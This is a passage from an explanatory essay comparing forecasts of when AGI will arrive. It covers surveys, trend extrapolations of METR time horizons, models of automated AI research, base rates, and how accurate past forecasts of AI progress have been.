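| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | None stated | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", which passes several tests of language, mathematics and game playing | None | August 2028 |
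| Metaculus | General AI, which must also pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
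| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None stated | 50% by 2098 |

### How much the question changes the date

The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although they come from the same survey. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, between 2047 and 2116, so it wasn't a fluke. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The survey's researchers aren't sure why the answers differ so much. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges, while "task" makes them think of something a computer could do.

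On Metaculus, forecasts for the harder question are about four years later than for the easier one. Robotics presumably accounts for some of that gap, because a system can't assemble a model car by reasoning alone. Erdil's forecasts also depend heavily on the milestone. He sees a substantial chance that AI will outperform every expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 11 years after that.

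However, definitions can't explain the largest gap in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional, which is if anything an easier standard than the AI Futures Project's milestone of beating top experts at virtually everything. Yet the institute's experts give a median date more than 20 years later than the date by which the AI Futures Project gives its harder milestone roughly even odds. The institute ran its survey before METR's study of Anthropic and the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and some of the experts have probably changed their forecasts since. But only an enormous revision would close the gap, so most of it must be real disagreement.

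Readers can also confuse the most likely year with the median, the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because they thought it was the most likely single year when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and less in every other year, but still have a median of 2032 because most of the remaining probability is spread across later years.

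### What the conditions leave out

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gives that an 80% chance. If we treat these as one person's answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The year with a 50% chance overall would be later than 2050, but we can't tell from the published result how much later.

The condition that nobody slows down matters more to the claim that AGI is coming regardless. To turn such a forecast into an ordinary one, we need two more numbers:

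P(AGI by a date) = P(no slowdown) × P(AGI by then if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AGI by then if slowdown)

Suppose Christiano is right that, without a slowdown, superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would reduce the chance of superintelligence within that year to 5%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.333 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 25%.

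A forecast that assumes people won't choose to slow down can't show that AGI will arrive whatever they choose. The forecasters don't claim otherwise. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Christiano also wants developers to slow down. Neither request would make sense if they thought nothing could stop AGI.

Estimating the chance of a slowdown may be the hardest part of forecasting AGI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, including the development of language models into chatbots and then agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions didn't. Whether governments restrain AI is a political question, so a good record of predicting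 benchmarks is little help in answering it.

### Dates from trends

The simplest way to get a date is to extend a trend until it reaches a level that seems to deserve the name AGI. For time horizons, the calculation is

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The table starts in April 2026 at 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and applies two doubling times that METR's data have supported.

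| Target horizon | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | April 2032 |

The choice of target matters about as much as the speed of the trend, and we can't determine by measurement which target is right. A system that succeeds half the time at well-specified, month-long tasks might still be unable to do an ordinary job for a month.

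Scaling laws can also produce a date. Epoch AI did this with its Direct Approach, which *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes. The idea is that a model able to write long texts indistinguishable from an expert's could do much of the expert's work. Recall that part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable and the rest is removable by training. The smaller the removable part, the more text an ideal judge needs to tell the model from a person. For the judge to be right with odds of ten to one takes roughly

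number of tokens = 2.3 / removable loss per token

Chinchilla's removable loss was 0.157, so the judge would need only about 15 tokens to tell its text from a person's. For the judge to need ten times as many, developers have to cut the removable loss tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings. At the 17 months per halving estimated earlier, that is nearly five years. AGI would therefore arrive more than nine years later if it requires passing for a person over 100,000 tokens rather than 1,000.

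Epoch AI's version accounts for human judges falling short of an ideal judge and for uncertainty about future spending. With its default settings, it gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI didn't present those numbers as its staff's overall view, because the settings mostly extended past trends.

### Dates from models of automated research

Unlike a trend line, the AI Futures Project's main model accounts for the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. In the model, more effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments. This speeds up research, which raises effective compute again. The forecast is the spread of results from running this loop many times with different assumptions.

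Until recently, this approach had made the project's dates later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. But in spring 2026, the project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues then used METR's study to estimate that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In response, they made several quick estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

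| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the main model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

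These estimates rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of those data, so they are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR overestimated how much AI contributes, several of the dates would be too early.

Before the study, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance by November. Someone who started at 4% would reach even odds only if METR's result were 24 times as likely with a speed-up this large as without one. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so the study might not be strong enough evidence by itself. Lifland and colleagues drew on other evidence too, and they may be right that their old model was wrong. They say they published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubt that correcting these would change the main conclusion.

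### Dates from surveys, base rates and judgement

Surveys produce a date by combining many people's forecasts. In its earlier rounds, AI Impacts asked each researcher for several points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. It fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, so it may not match any one researcher's forecast.

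For the latest round, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Having fewer of them might make the forecast dates too late, if they know about progress that others can't see, or it might reduce the effect of optimism among people who work on the technology.

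Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 therefore doesn't mean that most experts would be surprised by AGI in 2035.

A base-rate forecast uses how long similar efforts took and ignores the details of AI. Under Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander applied to new paradigms, a wait can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The wait for AGI has lasted 70 years if we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI its name. The rule then gives about a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 and a median arrival date of 2096. Counting from the transformer gives a median of 2035.

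Tom Davidson refined this approach in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), partly by counting growth in researchers and compute as well as years. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He meant it as a starting point for someone who hadn't yet looked at how well AI works, so it's a poor forecast to use in 2026, when there is so much evidence about that.

Many forecasters ultimately rely on judgement. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that there is no quantitative model or reference class for the chance of an AI takeover, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. The same caution should apply to his one-in-three chance of superintelligence. It draws on years of work on AI, but nobody could reproduce it from published data.

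### Whether faster research compounds

Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, AI finds much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement helps it find the next. Progress that would have taken ten years might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

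Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that. But if researchers have to fix those weaknesses before AI can take over research, he has the order wrong.

Zvi is between the two. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 slightly below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

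The difference in dates matters less in practice than it seems. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan even if the chance is only 20%.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Naam thinks the forecasts fail at this point, since agents inside OpenAI and Google do much worse on ordinary tasks than the benchmark trends imply. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a smaller gap, estimating that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. Its author doesn't think this gap is growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tests, while the author had expected them to be four times longer.

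The date depends more on whether the gap grows than on its size. With horizons doubling every four months, a constant threefold gap delays a milestone by about six months, and a constant 33-fold gap, Naam's figure for OpenAI, delays it by 20 months. If the gap also doubled every four months, horizons on real work would never reach the milestone. Another year of data from the companies could show whether the gap is growing.

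Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and says he wasn't seeing anything like the progress Patel described. Patel partly agrees. He has argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive, and he thinks it is wrong to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he still expects superintelligence by 2030, so he and his reader disagree mostly about how quickly the missing abilities will arrive.

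### Whether AI can acquire research judgement

Forecasters call the ability to choose worthwhile experiments "research taste". This still requires people, so Lifland and colleagues based their simplest extrapolation on it. In the typical run of their model that matches METR's speed-up, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026.

That is hard to reconcile with METR's own tests in November, when models designed no AI evaluations that its researchers found useful. Both findings could be right if AI is good at choosing small changes to a training method, where a quick experiment gives a score, but bad at deciding what is worth measuring. Research on making models more capable involves choosing many such small changes, but it is unclear how far a company could get on that alone.

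Mathematics is the best evidence that judgement can improve quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he had expected a larger gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Within months of solving such problems, AI was helping to settle famous open ones. But mathematicians can recognise a proof once somebody has found it, while it takes years to tell whether many research decisions were good.

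### How long deployment takes

Most milestones in the table concern what AI can do, and society could take years to adopt those capabilities. The AI Impacts survey tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Predictions of full automation, like Erdil's forecast of 2040, may also have to account for robots, factories, regulation and customers who prefer a human.

Economists at large banks expect little disruption soon. They forecast US growth of between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027 (The Business Times, *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, 2026). David Mericle of Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. He and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because a company could have an AI system that does all its research in December 2027 while employment statistics look much the same as a year before.

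The deployment gap also makes forecasts harder to test. If jobs and growth are normal in 2028, that could mean that AGI hasn't arrived, or that it has but businesses haven't adopted it. A forecaster who wants to be accountable has to name a capability that outsiders can check.

### Who has been right so far

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results, including his own from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

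| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
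| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

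The panel's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated it when Todd wrote. Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, so the outcome the experts were forecasting has very probably happened, 14 years before 2040. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

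*AI 2027* did well by comparison. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Company leaders look less accurate when they predict AGI itself. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. Both deadlines have passed. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which didn't happen across the software industry. That month, Anthropic also predicted that "powerful AI", smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction precisely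 enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. No released model is close to that description, though the deadline is still a few months away.

Legg has been unusually consistent. On his blog in 2011, he gave a mean arrival date for AGI of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. Few people took such dates seriously then. If AGI does arrive around 2028, his forecast will have been impressive.

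### Whether those who underestimated benchmarks are wrong about AGI

Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress on nearly every technical question are probably underestimating it for AGI as well. The AI Impacts surveys also point this way, since their date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, then 2047 and 2042. If forecasters used all the evidence they had, their dates should move later about as often as they move earlier. A long drift in one direction suggests that they keep adjusting too little.

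But the misses are less independent than they seem. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics or programming, where machines or experts can check an answer. Someone who underestimated how well reinforcement learning works on such problems would have been wrong about all four. The same person could still be right that AI will take much longer to learn jobs with no clear measure of success.

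The AI researchers also gave inconsistent answers. They expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a major open mathematics problem until 2054. Because of this inconsistency, we can't use the error in one forecast to correct the other.

In spring 2026, superforecasters' median forecast put AGI 21 years away. If AI progresses twice as fast as they assumed, a rough correction puts it ten or eleven years away, around 2036. For AGI to arrive by 2028, progress would have to be about ten times as fast as they assumed. None of the results Todd scored shows an error that large across general work. Someone could still defend 2028 by arguing that research will soon start to compound, but none of the questions he scored tested that.
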